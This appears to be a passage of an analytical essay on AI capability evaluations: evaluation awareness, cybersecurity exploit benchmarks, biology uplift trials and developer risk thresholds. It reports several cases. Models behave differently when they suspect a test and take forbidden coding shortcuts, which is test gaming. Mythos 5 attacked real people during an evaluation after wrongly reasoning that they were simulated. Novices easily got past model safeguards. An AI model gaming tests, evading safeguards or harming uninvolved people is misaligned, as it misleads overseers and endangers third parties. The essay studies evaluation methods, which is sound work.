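| Model | What the testers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Privately considered that it might be in a test | about 29% of transcripts |
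| Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's audit | Treated the situation as a test, and this shaped a choice | 43% of transcripts |
| Mythos 5.2, UK AISI's test | Considered whether it was in an evaluation | 96% of runs |

The 29% comes from the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, and the 96% from 凤凰网. The 43% comes from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The tests and definitions differ across the three rows, so they don't show a rise from 29% to 96%. The fair comparison is within Anthropic's audit, where the three earlier models scored between 32% and 36%.

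Anthropic bases the 43% on the model's internal activity as well as its words. Models don't always put their awareness into words, as Anthropic noted about Mythos 5 in June 2026, so a search of the written reasoning alone would miss some of it.

A 96% rate of suspecting a test doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 can tell tests from real use, because every one of those runs was a test. A model that suspected a test in every conversation would score 100%. Testers also need to know how often the model suspects a test in real conversations. If that rate were 90%, its suspicion would be almost no evidence of a test.

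Models sometimes mistake real situations for simulated ones, and one such case was serious. In July 2026, during one of UK AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

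### Effects on behaviour and on measured ability

A common worry is that models behave better when they suspect a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports something like this in Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's general-release model. In a programming task built to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative. The work took a couple of days and covered one task, and the added line was chosen because it had looked the most revealing in earlier experiments.

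OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a different pattern in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. All six models they tested handled warnings and restrictions worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for substantially raised its success rate if the stated purpose was correct and substantially lowered it if the purpose was wrong.

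The two results may be compatible. The line that worked on Fable 5.2 mentioned a benchmark that measured the agent's behaviour, which is close to stating the test's purpose. A model that treats the task as a programming contest may ignore a warning that it would respect if it recognised that the test was about warnings. Whatever the explanation, testers can't assume that awareness always makes a model look safer than it is. cheema similarly objects that Anthropic's 43% shows that awareness influenced choices, but not in which direction or by how much.

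The evidence above concerns what models choose to do. There is much less evidence about how wording and signs of a test affect what models can do, and the effect should often be smaller. For example, a model that doesn't know which scan reveals a clot won't learn this by recognizing that the patient is fictional. Deliberate underperformance is a possible exception, but by late 2025 UK AISI had seen it only when testers prompted it, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026).

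Recognising a test could still change an ability score in less dramatic ways. A model that recognises a medical teaching case can infer that the diagnosis is probably unusual, and so guess a rarer disease than it would in a clinic. If the program marking a coding task accepts shortcuts, a model that stops cheating when it suspects a test will score lower, even though it can program just as well. To check for these effects directly, evaluators could give a model the same problems with and without signs of a test, repeat each version several times, and record correct answers, refusals and shortcuts separately.

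## How much the tester reveals in cybersecurity evaluations

Cybersecurity researchers often deliberately vary how much information they give a model and publish a score for each level, as some medical researchers do with staged cases. The withheld facts concern a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software should prevent, such as reading another customer's files. An attacker has to find a vulnerability and then build an *exploit*, an input or program that takes advantage of it.

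Suppose a hotel-booking program doesn't check who is cancelling a reservation. Someone who has read a public notice about this flaw knows which part of the program to study and what should go wrong. With only the program, they may have to search hundreds of thousands of lines of code, nearly all of them correct, without knowing whether there is a flaw to find.

Many notices of software flaws go into a public database called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). A flaw is a *zero-day* while the software's makers don't know about it. After disclosure it is a *one-day*, and attackers can still use it against anyone who hasn't installed the fix.

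Source code, unlike the early stages of a medical case, already contains the facts needed to find the flaw, so a perfect reader with unlimited time would find it. Withholding a description of the flaw therefore limits the best possible score much less than withholding facts does in a medical case, and a low score without the description mostly reflects the difficulty of searching the code. If the tester also withholds the code, the model has to probe the running program, which is more like questioning a patient.

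### An early result with and without descriptions

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 15 known security flaws. GPT-4 worked as an *agent*, a model that can take actions with tools such as a terminal and a web browser. It exploited 87% of the flaws when given their published descriptions and 7%, or one of the 15, without them. Nine other models exploited none, even with the descriptions.

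The 87% figure is the share of flaws exploited in at least one of five attempts. A single attempt succeeded 40% of the time, which is the better estimate for an attacker who gets only one try.

People often cite the drop from 87% to 7% as evidence that models could use flaws but not find them. The details are less tidy. Without a description, success requires both steps:

$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{find})\times P(\text{exploit}\mid\text{found})$$

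Without the description, GPT-4 identified the right flaw in five of 15 cases but exploited only one of the five. If it had exploited 87% of them, its success rate with the description, it would have scored about 29%. So either the description also helped with the exploit, or the search left the agent too little room to finish. Fang and colleagues noticed that the agent took about as many actions without the description as with it, and suspected that this was partly due to the limit on how much text GPT-4 could handle. Five flaws are too few to show which explanation is right, and GPT-4 is now long out of date.

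### Guiding questions and published descriptions

*Cybench* (2024) consists of 40 *capture-the-flag* tasks from four competitions, in which the agent must break into a practice system and retrieve a secret string. A tester can run each task unguided or split it into subtasks, each with its own question. *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* gives an example in which the model is asked which file contains a flaw in a login check. The model learns from the question that such a flaw exists.

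Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest in the original unguided test, at 17.5%, followed by GPT-4o at 12.5%. With subtasks, o1-preview came first, so the guidance changed the ranking as well as the scores. The comparison is now of historical interest. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected organisations in April 2026, solves essentially all the tasks unguided.

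The 40 tasks in *CVE-Bench* (2025) use real flaws in web applications. In the one-day setting the agent gets a description of the flaw, and in the zero-day setting it has to find the flaw by interacting with the application. The paper reports success rates of up to 25% with the description and 13% without. *CyberEvolver* (2026), which tracks published results on the benchmark, lists the best original rates as 12.5% and 10.0%. Agents with the description solved about five more tasks by the first set of figures, and one more by the second.

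*CyberEvolver* also estimates that correcting the benchmark cut one of the best one-day results from about 57.5% to 12.5%. The benchmark's faults apparently inflated that score far more than a description ever did.

A description of the flaw can even make an agent perform worse. AutoGPT, one of the three original agents, sometimes did better without a description because it found and exploited an easier flaw than the one described. Agents tend to work on the problem they are given, even though they could ignore what the tester tells them.

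OpenAI's version of the test uses 34 of the 40 tasks and is harder in one respect because it gives the model neither the description nor the source code. Its scores can't be compared with one-day scores, even though both versions are called CVE-Bench.

### From a hint to the full report

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested agents at four levels of information on 40 flaws in 25 real software systems. Companies had paid rewards, known as bug bounties, for these flaws. At the first level, the agent got no information about the flaw. At the second, it got the general class of weakness, such as a missing permission check, and at the third it also got the title of the original bounty report. At the fourth, it got the whole report and had to exploit that particular flaw. The table compares the first and last levels, with up to three attempts at each task.

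| Agent | No information | Full report |
|---|---|---|
| Custom agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 67.5% |
| Claude Code | 5.0% | 57.5% |
| Custom agent, GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 55.0% |
| Codex, o3 | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| Custom agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 40.0% |
| Custom agent, o3 | 0.0% | 37.5% |
| Custom agent, DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | 37.5% |
| Codex, o4-mini | 5.0% | 32.5% |

GPT-4.1 found none of the flaws by itself but exploited more than half of them once it had the report. Codex with o3 ranked first at finding flaws and fourth at exploiting them, although refusals may have lowered its scores. Each flaw is worth 2.5 points, so the low scores are too close together to rank the agents reliably.

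The eight agents performed better when testers gave them more information. When testers named only the class of weakness, the total reward money the agents would have earned for finding flaws rose from $9,700 to $18,705. Some agents found the same flaws, and counting each flaw once gives a smaller rise, from $5,825 to $8,830.

Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker without that hint could run the agent repeatedly with a different class each time, since there are fewer than 1,000 recognised classes. They estimate that Codex with o3 used about $2.40 of computing per task at this level. At that rate, trying every class on one target would cost around $2,400, and trying only the common ones would cost much less. The attacker would also have to sort through false alarms from the wrong guesses, and the benchmark doesn't measure that work.

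The largest of these tests is CyberGym, which Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, built from 1,507 past flaws in 188 open-source projects. The agent has to produce an input that crashes the flawed version of a program but not the repaired one. It can receive four amounts of information:

- Level 0: the flawed program's code
- Level 1: the code and a short description of the flaw, typically about 24 words
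- Level 2: all of that, plus a record of where the program crashed
- Level 3: all of that, plus the fix and the repaired code

GPT-4.1 succeeded on 3.5% of tasks at level 0 and 9.4% at level 1, and did much better still at levels 2 and 3. Of the 142 tasks based on flaws disclosed after its training data ended, it solved five at level 0 and eight at level 1. The description given at level 1 may help less with flaws the model can't have read about, but a difference of three tasks is weak evidence.

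Elicitation mattered about as much as the description. On a sample of 300 tasks at level 1, GPT-5's score rose from 7.7% with minimal reasoning to 22.0% with high reasoning. o4-mini did badly partly because it often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, which is sensible in an assistant but ended the attempt in this test.

By 2026, the best models had little room left to improve on level 1. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 74%, and Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview essentially at the ceiling. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a post by the security company depthfirst, argues that a difference between 90% and 95% may mean little and that the industry should test whether models can find unknown flaws.

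### Finding the wrong flaw

A level 0 score on CyberGym is also a poor measure of discovery. The agent may look for any flaw, but it passes only if its input stops working after the target flaw is fixed. An agent that discovers a different and equally serious flaw fails, even though an attacker wouldn't care which flaw it was. This rule limits the score of even a perfect searcher, which has no way of knowing which flaw the tester has in mind.

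Wang and colleagues found 759 inputs that also crashed the repaired versions, and some of these revealed unreported flaws. They then ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on current versions of 431 projects without giving them a target. GPT-4.1 found seven previously unknown flaws and GPT-5 found 22, with four in common. Finding these 25 is better evidence of the models' ability to discover flaws than the 3.5% figure, though it doesn't show how many they missed.

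BountyBench could likewise give an agent no credit for finding a new flaw, because it accepts only flaws the researchers have already recorded for a system and attacks that visibly break the system.

*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) audited all 1,507 tasks and found inconsistent materials in 338 (22.4%). In 110 tasks, the description and the fix both pointed to a different defect from the one behind the reference crash. At level 1, a pass on such a task doesn't show that the agent reproduced the intended flaw, and a fail might mean that the description misled it. Epoch AI adds that the prompt doesn't make clear that the agent must use the described flaw. When any crash counts, leading models succeed more than 95% of the time.

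### What Epoch AI concluded about Mythos

Anthropic said that Mythos Preview was a leap forward in both finding and exploiting flaws. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 and treated the two as separate claims.

To assess exploitation, the reviewers combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. It was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some earlier comparisons had found little difference between the two models, partly because several benchmarks were near their maximum scores and partly because testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one released in April.

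The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret because scores were already near the maximum on every benchmark of finding flaws in source code. The reviewers therefore looked at results from organisations that used the model. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models as part of the same programme, and an organisation that searches its code far more than before should find more flaws even with an older model.

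The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily audited tool for transferring data, reported a much smaller benefit. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI tools had already found what there was to find. That seems likely, but it also makes curl a poor test for comparing the models, since even a much better model would find little in code with few flaws left.

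Epoch AI also cites a claim by the security start-up AISLE that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. The strength of this evidence depends on how much code the models had to look through. Recognising a flaw in a short extract is closer to BountyBench's full-report level than to a real search. *Will It Mythos?* (I've done some things, 2026), a developer's benchmark, separates recognition from search. Its creator first checked that Claude Opus could identify each of nine flaws found by Mythos when pointed directly at it, then set out to test whether models could find the same flaws without help.

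The reviewers concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploitation, while its advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious. That could still matter a great deal, because people have to check every report.

A single cybersecurity score would have hidden this difference between exploiting known flaws and discovering new ones. Most of the benchmarks in the index measure exploitation, so the "seven months ahead" figure is weak evidence about discovery. The two abilities also call for different responses. If models get better at exploiting published flaws, organisations need to install fixes faster, but faster updates don't protect against a flaw that only the attacker knows about.

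This may have changed since June. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is better at finding vulnerabilities (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

### Simulated networks without defenders

A working exploit is usually only one part of an attack. To test whether models can carry out the rest, UK AISI builds *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which the model must complete a long chain of steps. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network and takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. The institute estimates that the attack would take a person about 20 hours.

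UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole chain, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that a newer version completed the chain in six of ten attempts.

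Mythos Preview at first failed to complete a second range, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so UK AISI warned that the failure didn't necessarily mean it was weak at attacking industrial equipment. The newer version completed this range in three of ten attempts.

These networks are easier targets than many real ones. The agent starts with network access and faces no defenders, defensive software or penalty for setting off alerts. UK AISI says it therefore can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

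The length of the chain means that even mediocre defenders could make a large difference. Suppose they have a chance $q$ of stopping the attacker at each of the 32 steps. A completion rate of 60% without them would become

$$0.60\times(1-q)^{32}$$

which is 31% if $q$ is 2%, and 12% if $q$ is 5%. The real effect could be smaller, because an agent with no reason to be quiet in the test might be more careful if alerts mattered. Attackers can also do serious harm without finishing all 32 steps, and they can try many companies. Nobody has measured $q$ for these models, so the size of the inflation is unknown.

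The ranges could also understate what a well-funded attacker can do. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the paper on these ranges, found that performance rose with compute and did not plateau. UK AISI stopped each run of Mythos Preview at 100 million tokens and expected that a larger budget would have improved the results.

In July 2026, UK AISI tested several models on a copy of its own cloud systems with realistic defences in place. All of them found weaknesses worth fixing, including one that took five linked steps to exploit. Because the exercise was a search for problems to repair, it shows that models can find weaknesses in a defended system, but not how often an intruder using the models would get caught.

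### Which attacker each level describes

The right amount of information depends on the attacker whom the test is meant to represent.

| What the attacker has | Closest test | Attacker it represents |
|---|---|---|
| The code and nothing else | CyberGym level 0; BountyBench without information | Someone looking for unknown flaws in open-source software |
| A running website, without its code | OpenAI's version of CVE-Bench | An outsider attacking an online service |
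| A published description | CyberGym level 1; CVE-Bench one-day | Someone attacking systems that lack the latest fix |
| The fix itself | CyberGym level 3 | Someone who studies new fixes as they come out |
| Access to the network | UK AISI's ranges | Someone who has already got in, perhaps with a stolen password |

*Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) calls level 1 CyberGym's most realistic level and says that levels 2 and 3 leak parts of the solution. This is fair for a developer who has a bug report and needs to reproduce the problem. But fixes to open-source software are public, and Wang and colleagues note that attackers routinely study them to work out what was wrong. Level 3 is realistic for those attackers, and a level 1 score understates what a model could help them do.

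An attacker whose model can't find new flaws can also move to another row by waiting for the next disclosure or buying information from someone who has it. A low score at level 0 is therefore little comfort to an organisation that takes months to install fixes.

All these tests also supply a target that is ready to attack. *ReproBench* (2026) points out that benchmark builders normally install the right version of the software and get it running before the agent starts, and it makes this setup part of the task. Leaving out the setup inflates the score as a measure of attacks that require a private copy to practise on. It matters much less for attacks on a live website, which the owner has already set up.

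## From biology questions to work in a laboratory

A cyberattack happens on a computer, so a tester can let a model carry it out from start to finish. In biology, a language model mostly gives advice, and a person has to handle the cells, liquids and equipment, so the danger depends on the person as well as the model. Evaluators use the word *uplift* for how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it.

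Researchers have three main kinds of evidence about whether models could help someone misuse biology:

| Evidence | What the tester supplies | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Question sets | A clear problem in technical language, often with possible answers | The user, the materials and the manual work |
| Novices at a computer | The same kind of problem, a user and hours of time | The materials and the manual work |
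| Novices in a laboratory | A goal, a working laboratory and a list of materials | Obtaining the materials and setting up the laboratory |

The tests lower in the table are closer to real misuse, but they take longer, so the models are older by the time the results appear.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

Jasper Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025. It asks about laboratory methods and why experiments go wrong, and excludes explicitly hazardous material. In the format that developers now use, each question comes with four to ten statements and the model must select the correct ones. Marking is all-or-nothing, as it was for Rao and colleagues' textbook cases. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model of 2025 outperformed 94% of the expert virologists, even on questions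 in the experts' own specialities.

Models that anyone can download now do well on it too. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam with 12 other open models on the 107 questions that don't require an image. The best model, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4% and Beam scored 52.0%, while experts scored 21.1%. The other 172 questions in the current version need images, so these scores don't measure the ability to judge an experiment by looking at it.

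Virologists can score 21.1% under all-or-nothing marking even if they judge most statements about laboratory work correctly. If every question had six statements and mistakes were independent, experts would be judging about 77% of statements correctly and GLM-5.2 about 91%. Strict marking lowers both scores, but it lowers the experts' more, so the model's score is 2.7 times as high when its accuracy per statement would be only about 1.2 times as high. The model would still be making fewer than half as many mistakes. The strict rule is defensible because one wrong step in a laboratory can ruin weeks of work.

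The marking program also couldn't read some answers. The prompt included a template with a dollar sign before the placeholder for the letters. Some models copied the sign, so their answers counted as missing until Reflection AI changed the program to ignore it.

Refusals count as wrong answers on the virology test, and Reflection AI didn't report how many there were. It did report them for a separate free-text biology test, where Beam refused 4.9% of the time. Those refusals lowered its accuracy only from 39.8% to 37.9%.

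### Choosing an answer and writing one

Someone whose experiment has failed doesn't get a list of possible explanations to choose from. ProtocolQA, a set of questions about laboratory instructions that contain an error, began as a multiple-choice test, and OpenAI later made its own open-response version. *LABBench2* (2026) introduces a harder successor with longer and more complex instructions, in which the model sometimes has to find the error in the published document itself. The instructions changed too, so testers can't tell from the old and new scores how much the answer options helped. To measure this, they would have to give the same model the same faulty instructions with and without options.

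Reflection AI's results allow a rougher comparison. Beam scored 48.5% on 200 select-all questions about molecular biology and 37.9% on 96 free-text questions about research problems, ranking eighth of 13 models on both tests. Because the tests used different questions, the drop doesn't measure the effect of the format. But Beam's lead over human biologists didn't depend on having options to choose from, since it scored about 15 points above the experts' reference score on the select-all test and 24 points above it on the free-text test. One weakness of the free-text result is that three of the tested models marked the answers by majority vote.

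*BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) is closer to ordinary scientific work. Each of its 149 tasks gives the model a published set of instructions and a request, phrased as a scientist would phrase it, to extend or change them. The model writes a free-form answer, and a second model checks it against each marking criterion separately. This is a realistic test of how well a model can help a working biologist, but it is less realistic for a beginner, who may not know which instructions to start from or what needs changing.

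### Novices with the same questions

Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested whether people without biology expertise could use the knowledge in language models. Ten people with mostly non-scientific backgrounds answered questions from six written tests, alternating between tasks with access to several leading models from mid-2025 and tasks with access to only the internet. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did longer computer-based exercises, each with or without models.

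The main result is that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate", but this figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy without models was about 5%, which gives

$$\frac{0.05}{0.95}\times 4.16\approx 0.22,\qquad \frac{0.22}{1+0.22}\approx 18\%$$

in line with the reported rise to over 17%. Accuracy therefore rose about three and a half times, which is still a large effect.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while experts scored 22.2%. Random guessing would score about as well as the novices without models did on the shortest questions, where four statements allow 16 possible answers. Strict marking therefore showed almost nothing about what the novices without models knew. But novices with models also did better on a measure that gave partial credit, so the marking rule didn't create the uplift.

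The comparison with experts is less fair. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use models, while novices had up to 90 minutes. The result shows that a novice with models and plenty of time can beat an expert who has neither, but not that the novice has become as useful as the expert in a laboratory.

Models alone often beat novices using them. On the molecular biology questions, models alone scored 49.2% and novices with models scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, a broader set of biology questions, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. Bean and colleagues found a similar gap in their medical trial, but their participants had to describe the case themselves, while these novices could have pasted in the whole question and copied the answer. The researchers suggest that some of these novices didn't trust the models enough: 83% tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed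 uncertainty when comparing answers from different models.

The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. Novices with models scored 27.8% on it, and the best model alone scored 21.1%. But a few participants found questions from the test online, and the researchers ended that part of the study early, so the result is weak evidence that people improve on the models' answers.

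Supplying information can remove the apparent benefit of a model, as one of the longer exercises shows. In this multi-step virology task, Zhang and colleagues gave all participants the central scientific paper. Participants without models scored 58.2% and those with models scored 53.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers think providing the paper turned a search for the right literature into a reading exercise. That is plausible, though they also accidentally left part of the instructions out of the human version. If a real attacker would have to find the paper unaided, this test probably understates the uplift.

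The study also reports that 89.6% of participants with models had little trouble getting past the models' safeguards. The figure counts everyone whose notes gave no sign of such difficulty, so it may include people who had trouble but didn't mention it. In the virology exercise, two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts when researchers tested them alone.

Only ten people wrote all the answers, and some of them may have had experience evaluating models or writing prompts, so the average novice could easily do worse.

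Reflection AI ran an even smaller trial with 20 people who had no scientific or technical education. They had five hours to write a plan for making a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open model. An expert scored the plans. The average was 0.4 points with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi, but 17 of the 20 participants scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

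The trial had no group without a model, so it can't measure uplift directly. The average score is still an upper limit on the average uplift in this sample, because people without a model couldn't have scored below zero. Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The averages support this, but the person who scored 56 still matters, because misuse requires only a few people to succeed. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

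### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of uplift in physical laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76). All participants had four hours of training in using language models, then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

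The five tasks were pipetting accurately, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The people assessing their samples didn't know who had used a model. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

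The main outcome was success at all three middle tasks, which together imitate the process of making a virus. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) succeeded. The table shows the success rate with models divided by the rate without them, so a value above 1 means that people with models succeeded more often.

| Task | Ratio of success rates | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
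| Growing cells | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Assembling DNA | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
| All three middle tasks | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The closest to significance was in growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. People with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner on average.

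People often quote only the last row of the table, which is the least informative. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The researchers therefore looked for partial progress. They divided four of the tasks into smaller steps and found that, for 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, more people with language models than without them completed the step. These comparisons overlap heavily, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so the result is weaker evidence than the count suggests. Under a statistical model of each task, the probability that the language models helped people get further was between 81% and 96%.

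In a separate analysis, Hong and colleagues combined success rates across all five tasks and estimated that models would raise the success rate on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after the main results proved uninformative, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. Still, a modest benefit fits the data better than no benefit, and a very large average benefit from those models seems unlikely.

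### What a well-formed question already contains

The models in the laboratory trial were chosen because they did well on biology questions, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Their knowledge may have helped so little partly because an expert had written those questions. A good troubleshooting question states, in the right vocabulary, which method the person used, what they saw and which details might matter. Its writer has already done much of the diagnosis, like the writer of a medical vignette that mentions the swollen calf.

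A novice whose cells have died may know only that the dish looks wrong. When asking a model for help, they might leave out the detail that explains the problem because they don't know it is unusual. They may not notice if the model's answer is wrong, and they still have to carry out a correct one by hand.

Suppose a model answers 90% of well-formed questions correctly. If a novice asks such a question half the time and carries out good advice correctly 60% of the time, the two of them succeed in

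$$0.5\times0.9\times0.6=27\%$$

of cases, assuming that a poor question never gets a useful answer. A trained biologist who manages 95% and 90% would succeed in about 77%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a trial with novices can't estimate what the same model would do for a skilled user. The biologist might also have succeeded without the model, so a higher success rate doesn't necessarily mean more uplift.

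The participants' behaviour fits part of this explanation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because a video can show what careful handling or a healthy dish of cells looks like. About 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded a picture to one. But those who used the models more, or sent more pictures, were not significantly more likely to grow cells successfully, so encouraging more use might not have been enough.

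Besides the poor questions, the models' answers were a problem. When participants had to assemble DNA, the models often gave them incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models submitted their first request for materials sooner, but requested the correct ones at about the same rate as those without. A better model could give correct answers even if users did nothing differently.

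The models of late 2026 are at least a year newer than those in the trial, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. They point to newer biology tools that make fewer errors with sequences and instructions. The trial could also overstate real uplift, because it supplied a working laboratory and all the necessary materials. It didn't test whether models are more or less helpful in obtaining these.

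### How developers judged their 2026 models

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose shortage limits the development of new weapons.

In June 2026, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, calling the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached only CB-1, and held the same view of Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic also treated that model as having reached CB-1, and in November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2.

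These judgements may not all use the same standard, since Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Safeguards complicate them further. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong biology safeguards, while Mythos is for approved organisations. The safeguards limit what ordinary users can get from the model without changing what it can do.

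Trials with novices are somewhat relevant to CB-1 but almost irrelevant to CB-2, which concerns well-resourced teams. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic relied mostly on exercises in which experts and non-experts tried to get dangerous help from the model. According to *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, the risk determination depended mainly on the model's failure to provide strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and technical guidance with the right degree of confidence. The review criticises the reliance on labour-intensive exercises and calls for third-party tests.

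The criticism is reasonable, because a failed exercise, like a failed prompt, doesn't show that the model lacks the ability. But these abilities are hard to test automatically, and question sets would be a poor substitute, since many models already score above experts on them. Third parties could run the same kind of exercise with different experts, which would at least show how much the result depends on who takes part.

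In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. *Do AI Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels* argues that developers should commit before testing to which results would trigger more caution, which would leave less room for motivated reasoning afterward.

Tests with beginners leave out skilled users, who are already a practical concern. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". We can't tell from this how much Claude helped them.

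OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* describes a version of GPT-5.5 with further training, which does better than the ordinary model on beneficial biology tasks, often with less computation. OpenAI rates this version's biological and chemical capability as High, which is below its top level, Critical. A group able to train an open model further might achieve a similar improvement, so testing only the released version could understate what that group could do.

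Reflection AI was less concerned about Beam and rated its biological risk as Limited, meaning that Beam adds no material danger beyond comparable open models. Beam scored above the human reference on all four of the company's biology question sets, but so did its competitors on several of them. We can't tell from the rating whether open models as a group are safe, because a series of releases could add a lot of danger even if each one added only a little.

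## Designing the test and deciding whether a capability is dangerous

Some disputes over diagnosis and triage persist because two things changed at once. In Rao and colleagues' textbook cases, for example, both the facts and the question changed. A *crossed design* avoids this by testing the same cases under every combination of conditions.

### The same patients under every condition

For the woman with the embolism and 99 other patients, a tester could prepare three versions of each case: the complaint alone, the history and examination, and the full record. The model would diagnose each version in two formats, by choosing from five options and in its own words. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

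| | Complaint only | History and examination | Full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five options | 62% | 78% | 94% |
| Own words | 38% | 61% | 90% |
| Best attainable in own words | 45% | 70% | 98% |

The model scores 94% with the answer options and the full record, and 38% with only the complaint and no options. Removing the facts in the record lowers the score by 32 points if the model keeps the options and by 52 if it doesn't. Removing the options lowers it by 24 points when the model has only the complaint and by 4 when it has the full record. The 56-point gap can therefore be divided into 32 points for the facts and 24 for the options, or into 52 and 4, and neither division is the correct one. The 20-point difference between them is the interaction, and a tester who ran only two of the four combinations would miss it. In the triage replication, the interaction between wording and answer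 format was 4.5 points.

The answer options also give the model information, because they rule out every disease that isn't listed. To separate the effect of this information from the effect of choosing a letter, the tester could add a third format that shows the list but asks for a written answer.

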